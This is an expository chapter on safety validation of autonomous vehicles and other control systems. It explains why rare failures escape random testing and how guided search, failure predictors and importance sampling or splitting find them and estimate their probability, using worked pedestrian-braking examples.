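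In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) removed the restriction that every run had to start from the same state. Their diffusion model generates sensor errors for any starting positions and speeds of two cars at an intersection. They trained a separate network for each direction from which the other car could arrive. For the direction with the rarest collisions, random simulation took 707 million runs to produce 1,028 collisions. The diffusion model produced collisions in 21 per cent of its runs and covered 80 per cent of the known ones, while the cross-entropy method found none. For the other three directions, 0.5 to 1.6 per cent of the model's runs ended in a collision, and from the west it covered 43 per cent of the known failures.

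Results are more modest when simulation runs are expensive. Warner and colleagues tested their truck planner with two guided searches, adaptive stress testing and the diffusion model. They trained the diffusion model on 1,000 runs, a hundredth of the number used for the F-16. Its collisions were more varied and far more likely under the assumed errors than those from adaptive stress testing, but each cost 52 cents of computing, compared with 2.3 cents. It found only nine collisions, too few to show how much of the failure region it had learned.

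A failure may also require two rare events to coincide. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, call this *multiplicative rarity*. If one input in 1,000 makes a failure possible, and one run in 1,000 with such an input fails, random sampling needs about a million runs to find a failure. The researchers train a diffusion model on inputs together with the resulting runs, and use a learned score to shift its samples towards failure. Their method matched or outperformed established methods on the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. Their proof that the shift makes failures more frequent assumes that the score tends to rank failing runs above safe ones, so a flat score would again leave the search without guidance.

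### What the choice of parameters rules out

Testers usually reduce a large input space by choosing perhaps ten parameters to vary and fixing everything else. This makes the search feasible, but no search of the reduced space can find a failure that occurs only when the fixed parameters take other values.

Suppose the tester of the braking car gives every pedestrian a light coat and varies only the sun. The car stops 1.67 m short of the pedestrian in ordinary light and 0.67 m short in low sun. These two runs cover the whole scenario space, so the tester has proved that the car is safe within it, and more runs or a better algorithm would not find a failure. But if the sun is low in 10 per cent of encounters and clothing is dark in 30 per cent, as assumed earlier, the car still hits the pedestrian in the 3 per cent that combine the two.

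Test templates for real cars have similar gaps. The European safety programme Euro NCAP uses a template in which the car ahead brakes. Parashar and Fan (2026) point out in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* that this template varies only the speeds of the two cars. It leaves out circumstances such as roadworks, which make failures much more likely.

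*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a template can help or hinder a search. It compared a cross-entropy search, which filled in the numbers of a prepared manoeuvre, with a learned adversary that steered and accelerated freely. Both tried to make the vehicles behind them crash. In a single-lane line of cars, the template search found 528 counterexamples per 1,000 runs and the free adversary found 104. On a multi-lane highway, the template search found 118 and the free adversary 155, but the free adversary's runs took two to three times as long, so the template search still found more counterexamples per hour.

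### Widening the scenario space

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose what to vary. In *AutonomyLens* (2026), a language model drafts test scenarios from written requirements and suggests parameters and variations, which developers then review. For the braking car, it might well suggest varying clothing. But *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, reports that language models have trouble choosing ranges for speeds or cut-in distances, and that they can produce different scenarios from descriptions with the same meaning. In one case, the phrase "a car in front does not move" did not produce a car that blocked the way.

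Simulator feedback catches some of these errors. *Teach-to-Crash* uses two language models to revise scenarios based on simulation results, because without those results the models have no evidence of whether a revision raised the collision rate or only changed the text.

*Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from a failure that a search has already found. A language model then varies the surrounding road users, routes and weather, with the goal of keeping the cause the same. The method preserved the cause 6.7 percentage points more often than a baseline given the same number of attempts, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.104). When borderline cases were also counted, the gain was 10.6 points (p = 0.011). Because the method starts from known failures, it gives little help in finding unknown ones.

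Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPHINX* that a language model's general knowledge of traffic may have little to do with the weaknesses of a particular driving system. They look inside the driving network for the image regions that influenced its decision and for signs of uncertainty. One model turns this evidence into a diagnosis, and another turns the diagnosis into new scenarios. For example, if the network attended to lane markings while a pedestrian stepped out, the next scenarios would test how well it notices pedestrians. Retraining on these scenarios made the driving networks more robust than retraining on those from earlier generators. But the method needs access to the network's internals, which a black-box tester lacks.

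Driving logs and crash records supply test conditions without anyone having to think of them. Parashar and Fan took 2,295 crash reports on automated vehicles from the US road safety agency NHTSA and used a language model to turn the written accounts into simulated scenarios. Of the 1,911 reports with a readable account, they kept the 235 in which both parties were driving straight on or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements. They carried over categories for road type, the presence of roadworks and the two parties' movements, but not for light or clothing, so the collision in the original example could be missed again.

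## Why rare failures do not show up in testing

Even if the tester varies every condition that matters, random runs may never produce the combination that causes a failure. A short calculation gives the chance of missing it.

### The chance of seeing no failure

Suppose the tester draws runs at random from the operating distribution, and each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. One run passes with probability 1 − p, two runs both pass with probability (1 − p)², and N runs all pass with probability

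(1 − p)^N

If one run in 100 fails, the probability of seeing no failure in 100 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. In 300 runs it is 5 per cent.

To find the number of runs for any small p, set (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top is almost exactly −3, and the bottom is close to −p, so

N ≈ 3 / p

If a system fails with probability p on each run, a tester needs about 3/p runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 4.6/p for a 99 per cent chance. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use the same rule in reverse, since a complication that has not occurred in n operations may still have a risk of up to 3/n.

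### One collision in 100,000 runs

Now make the conditions in the pedestrian example rarer than before. The pedestrian steps out between 14.5 and 17 m ahead of the car in 1 run in 100, and otherwise far enough ahead for the car to stop in any conditions. The sun is low in 1 run in 100, and her clothing is dark in 1 run in 10. The car needs 14.33 m to stop if only one of these two conditions holds and 17.33 m if both do, so it hits her only when all three coincide. If the three are independent,

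p = 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

The table uses two running times from the earlier section on cost, 83 s for a photorealistic robot simulator and 2 s for a simple one, on one machine.

| Random runs | Chance of seeing no collision | Time at 83 s per run | Time at 2 s per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 10 days | 6 hours |
| 100,000 | 37% | 96 days | 2.3 days |
| 300,000 | 5% | 288 days | 7 days |
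| 460,000 | 1% | 442 days | 11 days |

The seven days are useful only if the fast simulator can produce the collision. *SimFusion* (2026), a method that divides tests between a simple and a detailed simulator, checked this by taking a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and rerunning them in the detailed one. There, 20 per cent of the sampled tests of automatic emergency braking failed, as did 16 per cent of those of the motion planner FrenetiX. Searching only in the simple simulator allowed the most tests but found the fewest failures.

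The result also assumes that the two conditions are independent. If people wear dark clothing more often in winter, when the sun is low for more of the day, the conditions occur together more often than the product of their probabilities. If 3 in 10 pedestrians wear dark clothing when the sun is low, p triples and the tester needs only 100,000 runs.

Clothing and light can be linked in real traffic too. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drove three car models at 25 mph towards a dummy that crossed a track in various outfits and at three levels of lighting. Two of the three cars hit the dummy most of the time, according to Safety and Health Magazine. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) suggests that clothes that make people easier for drivers to see may hide them from automatic braking. People put on such clothes because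 it is dark, so a tester who drew clothing and lighting independently would underestimate how often high-visibility clothes and darkness occur together.

Some testers start from ordinary conditions and vary one factor at a time. With the pedestrian 30 m ahead, a high sun and light clothing, the car stops 16.67 m short of her. Moving her to 15 m reduces that margin to 1.67 m, while a low sun or dark clothing alone reduces it to 15.67 m. None of these changes causes the collision, however often the tester repeats the test, and neither does any pair of them. NIST gives a similar software example, a fault that appears only if an altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2.

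### Failures with and without a slope

The collision is rare, but a guided search finds it quickly because each condition brings the car closer to the pedestrian. Such a failure has a *slope*, meaning that the score falls step by step as the conditions approach it. A failure has no slope if the score stays the same until the last condition is in place.

Suppose a software update removes the effect that each condition has on its own. The detection delay then stays at 0.5 s with low sun or dark clothing alone, but is still 0.9 s with both.

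| Step-out | Low sun | Dark clothing | Score before update | Score after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | no | no | +16.67 m | +16.67 m |
| 30 m | yes | no | +15.67 m | +16.67 m |
| 30 m | no | yes | +15.67 m | +16.67 m |
| 30 m | yes | yes | +12.67 m | +12.67 m |
| 15 m | no | no | +1.67 m | +1.67 m |
| 15 m | yes | no | +0.67 m | +1.67 m |
| 15 m | no | yes | +0.67 m | +1.67 m |
| 15 m | yes | yes | −2.33 m | −2.33 m |

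A search that changes one condition at a time, and keeps each change that lowers the score, reaches the collision on its fourth run before the update. After the update, the search still moves the pedestrian closer, but then changing the sun or the clothing alone does not lower the score, so it stays at +1.67 m.

The lack of a slope is a small obstacle when only two conditions are left to guess. A falsifier can sample conditions more often than they occur on the road. If it picks low sun and dark clothing independently, each with probability one half, one run in four combines them, and random search finds the collision almost at once even though it is rare in traffic. Failures that give the search no slope to follow become hard to find when they also fill a tiny part of the scenario space, for instance because many conditions must hold together.

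The next table shows how quickly the search gets harder as conditions are added. Each condition is either present or absent, the failure occurs only when all of them are present, and each run takes 83 s. With a slope, the search needs one run in ordinary conditions and at most one more per condition. Without a slope, it tries the combinations in random order.

| Conditions needed | Runs with a slope (at most) | Runs without a slope (average) |
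|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 (6 minutes) | 4.5 (6 minutes) |
| 10 | 11 (15 minutes) | 513 (12 hours) |
| 20 | 21 (29 minutes) | 524,289 (504 days) |

*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) tests what happens when the reward no longer indicates how close a search is to finding a failure. A car approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 m/s, and the search controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's estimate of her position and speed. In the easy version, the reward includes the distance between the car and the pedestrian. The other two versions leave out this distance and start the pedestrian further from the car's lane, so a collision takes unlikely disturbances. The hard version also doubles the number of time steps.

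| Version | Reinforcement learning | Monte Carlo tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: distance in the reward, 50 steps | collision | collision | collision |
| Medium: no distance, 50 steps | none | collision | collision |
| Hard: no distance, 100 steps | none | none | collision |

Without the distance, the reward during a run only steers the search towards ordinary behaviour. The pedestrian's starting position also changed between the easy and medium versions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the score.

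Go-Explore, an algorithm first known for solving video games with few rewards, succeeded on all three. It stores the moments it has reached, together with the disturbances that led there. It then picks one, favouring those it has seldom visited, replays the run up to that point and continues with random disturbances. A search can therefore find some failures by spreading its effort widely, even without a measure that shows it is getting closer to them. That probably works only when such failures fill a reasonable share of the space, because Go-Explore still has to reach them by chance.

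A pass-or-fail score gives the search no slope to follow, even when the system approaches failure gradually. In a robot-arm task where each run either succeeds or fails, Parashar and colleagues found that a version of their method without deliberate exploration did about as well as random sampling. That version learned only from the failures already in its starting data. The same problem occurs in testing ordinary software. According to *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), true-or-false conditions in Java programs create flat areas in the score used to generate tests automatically, so the search can reach some parts of a program only through random changes.

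Nobody knows what share of driving failures have near-failures close by that could guide a search to them. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* found many near-failures in simulated drives that ended safely, and many of these became failures after very small changes. That is good evidence that failures with near-failures close by are common. But the method searches only around near-failures, so it cannot show how many failures have none nearby.

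Random runs may also give too little information to map a known danger. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) tried to identify the hazardous region of a four-parameter driving test. Random runs gave the method almost no hazardous examples, and its match with the true region scored 0.029, where 1 is perfect. Runs from a guided search gave better results.

### Searching for rare behaviour without a score

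Testers can also search for unfamiliar behaviour instead of low scores. Wehbe and Bak (2025), in *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)*, record the sequence of discrete states, such as the gears of a transmission, that a system passes through in each run. They assume that inputs with the same sequence form a convex region, so if two runs produce the same sequence, every input on the straight line between them should too. The method skips those inputs and simulates points far from all known regions.

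In one benchmark, an object moves across a grid, and the sequence is the list of cells it visits. In 5,000 runs the method found more than 136 different sequences on average, while 100,000 random runs found fewer than half as many. In a model of a gear engaging, the method needed 516 runs to find 30 sequences, and random sampling needed 4,358. The gain was usually smaller, averaging a factor of about six over 16 versions of the grid benchmark.

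Wehbe and Bak acknowledge that their assumption is unlikely to hold strictly in real systems. In the earlier example with the sun's direction, the car stops safely with the sun 60° to the left and 60° to the right, and it passes through the same states (cruising, braking and standing) both times. The method would therefore classify every direction in between as safe and never simulate the collision at 40°.

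### A simulated humanoid that rarely falls

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, gave the classic demonstration of a failure that random testing misses. The researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, used reinforcement learning to train five agents (control programs) to keep a simulated human body standing from varied starting poses. They counted a fall when the head dropped below a fixed height. Each agent trained on almost 300,000 attempts, or *episodes*, after which the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes.

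At a rate of one fall per 110,000 episodes, a test of 300,000 episodes, as many as in training, has a 6.5 per cent chance of showing no fall. Test runs are usually much shorter than training. A test of 10,000 episodes has a 91 per cent chance of showing no fall, and the developer could easily conclude that the agent never falls.

A guided search gets little information here because each episode returns only "fell" or "stayed up". Uesato and colleagues estimate that the cross-entropy method, for example, would need far more than 300,000 episodes to collect enough falls.

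They solved this with data from the training itself. Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, so the training records contained many falls. A neural network learned from these records to predict the probability of a fall from the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's movements. The search for a fall by the finished agent then had three steps:

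1. Draw 10,000 starting poses at random from the same distribution as in an ordinary test.
2. Simulate only the pose with the highest predicted probability of a fall.
3. If the agent stays up, draw new poses and repeat.

Uesato and colleagues applied the same idea to a car in a racing simulator, where the starting condition is the shape of the track and a failure is a collision with a wall. The table gives the median number of episodes until a failure for five agents per task.

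| Task | Random testing | Search with predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Standing humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 |

For the humanoid, random testing would take 77 hours on average to find a fall. The search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Choosing from 100,000 poses at a time instead of 10,000 cut the median to 11 episodes, and choosing from 1,000 raised it to 173.

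Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting poses that had caused falls during training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall, and for one of the five agents it found none. An agent can learn to handle the poses it has met and still fall from others.

Weaker versions of the agent fail more often, so their failures can guide the search for the final version's rare ones. For example, an early version of the braking car might hit pedestrians in dark clothing and also hit pedestrians in low sun, while the final version fails only when both conditions occur together. A predictor trained on the early version learns that each condition is dangerous and ranks their combination highest. Its predicted probabilities may be far too high for the final version, but this doesn't matter because the search uses only the ranking.

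The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to the failures of its weaker versions, and Uesato and colleagues say that it is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike. For example, a software update that makes the car overlook pedestrians with umbrellas would cause a failure unlike any in the records. The experiments give some reason for concern, since the humanoid's reliability did not rise steadily during training and a later version could be worse than an earlier one. Still, the assumption held well enough to save a great deal of time on both tasks tested, which used simple inputs instead of camera images.

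### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to learn from as well as hard to find. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this the *curse of rarity*. Dangerous events are so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that most of the data contain almost no information about them. This affects both the driving software, which must learn to handle dangerous situations, and a learned adversary, which must discover how to cause them.

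Training adjusts a neural network's parameters in the average direction indicated by many examples. Suppose a network has a single parameter. Each dangerous run pushes it up by 1, which is the right direction, and each ordinary run pushes it up or down by 1 at random. If one run in 100,000 is dangerous, the true average push is 0.00001. The random error of an average over N runs is 1/√N, so it takes 10 billion runs for the error to shrink to the size of the true average push.

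If the training program instead counts every ordinary run as zero, the average push is the same, but the variance (the square of the random error) is 100,000 times smaller, so 100,000 runs are enough. Liu and Feng prove a general form of this result. If ordinary data contribute nothing on average, and the size of the pushes does not depend on whether a run is dangerous, then using all the data gives a variance at least 1/ρ times as large as using only the dangerous data, where ρ is the share of dangerous data. They applied this to training adversarial traffic for safety tests, keeping only the dangerous moments.

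Deciding which runs to keep is difficult. An earlier version of the article, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), warns that the network needs near misses as well as collisions, because it has to learn both what works and what fails. Even in a run that ends in a collision, the long stretch before anything goes wrong may contain no useful information.

A model that predicts danger from the current situation would help with this choice, but it must learn from the same unbalanced data. Liu and Feng report that standard methods for handling unbalanced data work for ratios up to about 1,000 to 1, whereas driving data often exceed a million to 1. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, found that existing predictors either raise too many alarms or miss dangerous events. They train their own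 predictor in stages, using each stage to raise the share of dangerous examples in the data for the next.

Engineers often discuss these problems as the *long tail*, the many situations that are each very rare but together make up a real share of what a system encounters. Liu and Feng argue that the rarity of each dangerous event causes the difficulty, and that the shape of the distribution is not essential.

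Random testing can find many failures and still miss most failure modes. Suppose a car has 1,000 unrelated failure modes, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per run. One run in 100 fails, so failures are easy to find. In 10,000 random runs, the tester sees about 100 failures from about 95 different modes. If the developers fix all 95 without introducing new faults, the failure probability falls only from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 110.

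## Sampling that favours failures, and what it can still miss

Random runs measure how often a system fails, but they seldom include rare failures. Testers can find those with a guided search, though the search doesn't show how often they would occur. *Importance sampling* can supply that probability by weighting each failure to correct for drawing dangerous conditions too often.

### Weighting each failure

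As before, p(x) is the probability of the disturbances x in use. Let q(x) be the probability with which the tester draws them, a distribution that researchers call the *proposal*. The failure probability is the sum of p(x) over all failing runs, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

P(fail) = sum over failing x of p(x) = sum over failing x of q(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from q, in which a failing run counts p(x)/q(x) and a safe run counts zero. The tester can therefore simulate N runs from q and compute

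estimate = (1/N) × sum of the weights w(x) = p(x)/q(x) of the failing runs

If q(x) is above zero for every failing x that can occur under p, this estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals P(fail). A failure that q never draws is left out of the sum.

The rare collision from the previous section needs a close step-out (1 run in 100), a low sun (1 in 100) and dark clothing (1 in 10), so it happens once in 100,000 runs. If q draws each condition half the time and leaves everything else as in p, one run in eight ends in a collision, and each collision has the weight (1/100,000) / (1/8) = 0.00008. If 100 of 800 runs fail, the estimate is 100 × 0.00008 / 800 = 0.00001, which is the true value, with a standard error of about 9 per cent. Random sampling from p would take about 11 million runs to reach the same precision, or 30 years at 83 s per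 run instead of 18 hours.

The ideal q draws only failures, each in proportion to its probability under p. Every weight then equals P(fail), so a single run gives P(fail) exactly. But building this q requires knowing P(fail) and all the failures, so practical methods try to approach it in steps.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method picks q from a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as bell curves with adjustable means. It starts with q equal to p and repeats the first four steps below:

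1. Draw a batch of runs from q.
2. Select the runs with the lowest scores, for example the worst 20 per cent. If more than that share fail, select all the failures.
3. Give each selected run its weight p/q.
4. Refit the parameters of q to the weighted runs.
5. Once failures are common, draw a fresh sample from the final q and compute the estimate.

The weights in step 3 pull q towards likely failures rather than extreme ones.

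Ignoring random variation, the method proceeds as follows on the four rows of the original table, with the earlier probabilities for sun and clothing:

| Round | Low sun under q | Dark clothing under q | Runs that collide | Runs selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 3% | all with a score of 0.67 m or less |
| 2 | 27% | 81% | 22% | collisions only |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | none needed |

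In the third round, every run is a collision with weight 0.03, so the estimate is exact. The method depends on the near misses in the first round. If the score stayed at +1.67 m until both conditions held, the worst 20 per cent would be tied with all the other safe runs, and the refit would leave q unchanged.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* needs no proposal. It breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones:

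P(fail) = P(score below level 1) × P(score below level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

*Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which applies the method to a problem in statistics, cites work by Kahn and Harris from 1951 as its origin. In the adaptive version, the runs themselves determine the levels:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs from p.
2. Set the level at the score that the worst 100 runs stay below.
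3. Discard the other 900 and copy the 100 until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change the disturbances of each copy slightly at random. Accept a change with a probability that depends on how likely the new disturbances are under p, and reject it if the score rises above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until at least 100 runs fail, then multiply the shares.

Five stages with a share of 1 in 10 each give an estimated failure probability of 1 in 100,000. They take about 5,000 runs, and if the runs in each stage are independent, the standard error is 21 per cent of the estimate. The same number of random runs would contain no failure 95 per cent of the time.

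*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes another version, which splits runs partway through. When a run reaches a new level, the tester saves the simulator's state, as in the tree searches described earlier, and starts several continuations from there.

*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) points out that how well splitting works depends strongly on the levels. Levels cannot be placed where the score is flat. After the software update in the previous section, a low sun or dark clothing alone no longer lowers the score, so the method can reach close step-outs but must then find, in a single step, a combination that occurs once in 1,000 runs. A batch of 1,000 runs would contain no collision 37 per cent of the time.

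### Driving experiments

Full driving software takes so long to simulate that *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls importance sampling or splitting essential, even when the simulations run on a computing cluster.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to highway driving in a photorealistic simulator. The tested car shared a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five others. The researchers learned p from recordings of real traffic on that road. The disturbances were the vehicles' starting positions, headings and speeds, plus 404 parameters of the neural network that drove the other five, so the search had about 500 dimensions. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a small threshold.

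Under the learned q, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20 per cent faster. Sampling from q produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling, and up to 18 times as many for software that drove from camera images. These figures exclude the runs used to learn q, which numbered 500,000 for the software without a camera. The gain was modest partly because O'Kelly and colleagues kept q close to p to keep the weights numerically stable.

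*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard levels of splitting with a gradual penalty. It multiplies the probability of each safe run by exp(−β × distance from failure) and raises β in stages. At β = 1 per metre, a run that stops 1.67 m short of a collision keeps 19 per cent of its original probability, one that stops 0.67 m short keeps 51 per cent, and a collision keeps all of it. The method follows the slope of the score to find failures, and uses neural networks to reshape each stage's distribution so that it overlaps with the next.

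Each method had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls, and each test was repeated ten times. The table converts the results into typical errors, as a percentage of the true failure probability.

| System | Failures per million runs | Random sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a car on a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
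| Rocket landing, second design | 240 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing game, first driver | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, second driver | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The two racing drivers had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but the first failed badly more than twice as often. The hill controller had been formally proven to succeed from a standing start, but it failed when a tiny random starting speed took it outside the conditions of the proof.

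Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, achieved much larger gains by changing only a few moments of each run. The surrounding vehicles mostly drive as in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them may make a dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network learns the probability of these manoeuvres only from critical moments, and its reward favours low variance in the final estimate.

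On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million ordinary runs of 400 m, and in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs with the trained traffic. To estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, Feng and colleagues needed 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. If every crash had carried the same weight in the estimate, about 9,400 tests would have been enough, so the unequal weights increased the number of tests needed about tenfold.

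They then put a real car, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual vehicles. The estimates took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, not counting training. By calculation, reaching the same precision in ordinary traffic would take 25 million and 21 million tests. The trained traffic covers only road layout and moving vehicles, so it could not reveal a collision that depends on a low sun.

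For tests of traffic behaviour, these speed-ups supersede the 2- to 20-fold speed-up from 2018. But the virtual vehicles came from SUMO, a traffic simulator that models movements and not camera images, so the 2018 experiment remains the closer precedent for testing a car's vision.

Newer work has also improved on the cross-entropy method. In state-dependent importance sampling, Delecki and colleagues choose each disturbance according to the current state, for example pushing a pendulum further in the direction it already leans. A neural network supplies the mean and spread of the disturbance at every step, and a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. To train the network, they keep a collection of runs, replace them with new ones that are more likely to represent real failures, and refit the network to the collection.

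The comparison of the methods covered four systems with failure probabilities between 20 and 66 in a million. Each estimate used 50,000 runs, and the table gives the average error over ten trials.

| System | Dimensions | Random sampling | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
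| Car at a crosswalk | 500 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 1,200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

None of these systems processes camera images, and 50,000 runs would take 48 days on one GPU at 83 s each.

### The failure mode that the sampler does not know

Suppose the car in the example also never detects a pedestrian carrying a ladder, and hits her however far ahead she steps out. This happens in 3 of every 100,000 encounters, which raises the true failure probability to 4 in 100,000. The tester doesn't know about this failure and uses the same q as before, which makes close step-outs, low sun and dark clothing common but leaves ladders as rare as they are on the road.

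In 800 runs, the chance that no ladder appears is 97.6 per cent. In that case the tester sees about 100 collisions from slow detection and reports a collision rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of 9 per cent. The estimate is a quarter of the true rate, but the standard error does not show this because it reflects only the spread among the failures in the sample. With 8,000 runs the standard error shrinks to 3 per cent, but the chance that no ladder appears is still 79 per cent.

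The estimate is nevertheless unbiased, because q can still sample a ladder. Very rarely, a ladder appears in otherwise ordinary conditions. Such conditions are common under p and rarer under q, so this one collision has a weight of about 7 and raises the estimate from 800 runs to 0.0088, or 220 times the true value. Many estimates that are too low and a few that are far too high average to the true value, but a tester who runs one campaign will almost certainly get a low one.

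Delecki and colleagues measured this effect on their pendulum, which can fall left or right. The cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction, and its estimates were on average 54 per cent too low. These estimates varied by only 5 percentage points across the ten trials, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error. Estimates from random sampling varied by 99 points.

Feng and colleagues had a related problem in training. When the network learned from traffic it was controlling, crashes became much more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the finished test environment underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy instead.

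Splitting can lose a failure mode in the same way. If the 100 runs that survive the first level all have a low sun, small changes to them are unlikely to produce a run with a ladder on a bright day.

### How weights break down in many dimensions

Weights can also fail when q covers every failure. Suppose a run has d independent disturbances, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under p. The tester shifts every mean to 0.5 to make large values more common. The weight of a run is then the product, over all its disturbances, of

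exp(−0.5x + 0.125)

The average weight under q is always 1, so the tester can use the second moment, the average squared weight, to measure how unequal the weights are. Each dimension multiplies the second moment by exp(0.25), or about 1.28, so over d dimensions it is exp(0.25d).

| Dimensions | Second moment of the weights | Median weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 148 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.000004 |

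Dividing the number of runs by the second moment of the weights gives a rough estimate of how many random runs the weighted sample is equivalent to. In three dimensions, 1,000 weighted runs are equivalent to about 470 random runs. In 100 dimensions, it takes 72 billion weighted runs to match a single random run. Half of all weights in that case are below 0.000004, and the average stays at 1 only because of a few very large weights that the tester will never see.

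This calculation applies to failures unrelated to the shift. If the shifted numbers are position errors and the car hits a pedestrian because of her ladder, the collision will usually add almost nothing to the estimate. If the shift leads directly towards a failure, the failing runs can have small, similar weights and the estimate can be accurate. Delecki and colleagues note that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions but that a well-designed proposal reduces it, and their 9 per cent error in 1,200 dimensions supports this.

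Feng and colleagues reduce this problem by having the surrounding vehicles drive normally at most moments. At those moments p and q are equal and the weight is exactly 1, so a long run does not automatically produce extreme weights. According to Liu and Feng, the high variance of importance sampling is why many earlier methods could handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

### Mixtures, clipping and searches for several modes

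A common safeguard is to draw some of the runs from p itself. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α from a region where they expect failures and the rest from p. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if half the runs come from p. The cap lets them compute an upper bound on the failure probability that holds for a finite number of runs:

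bound = estimate + √(2V × ln(2/β) / N) + 7 × ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)) × 1/(1 − α)

Here V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − β.

The mixture does not make ladders more common, so 800 runs would still usually contain none, but the bound allows for that. With 800 runs, α = 0.5 and 95 per cent confidence, the last term alone is 0.022, more than 500 times the true failure probability. Reducing this term to 4 in 100,000 takes about 430,000 runs. A tester who uses the bound cannot make the false claim in the ladder example, but loses most of the speed that importance sampling was meant to provide.

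Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated drone with 12 state variables. About 1.37 per cent of the drone's starting conditions led to a failure. With a million runs, the bound was 1.38 per cent, compared with 1.43 per cent for the standard bound from random sampling. Their learned failure region missed some failures, which reduced the benefit of sampling more heavily from it, so they drew only 15 per cent of the runs from that region.

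*Clipping* replaces any weight above a limit with the limit itself. This prevents one run from dominating the estimate, but it can only lower the result. With a limit of 1, the ladder collision in ordinary conditions would count as 1 instead of 7. Clipping can therefore understate the risk unless the tester adds a bound on the part removed.

Other methods use some of their simulations to look for further failure modes. In each round, Moss and colleagues fit a statistical model to the earlier results, then simulate three new inputs. One input lies where the model is most uncertain, one on the predicted border between safe and failing inputs, and one inside a predicted failure region. The first two choices initially favour likely conditions, but this preference fades, so the search eventually explores unlikely conditions too. They then use the model to estimate the failure probability on a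 grid of 500 × 500 points. This is feasible for the two variables in their runway test, angle of approach and distance, but an equally fine grid in 20 dimensions would have far too many points for any computer.

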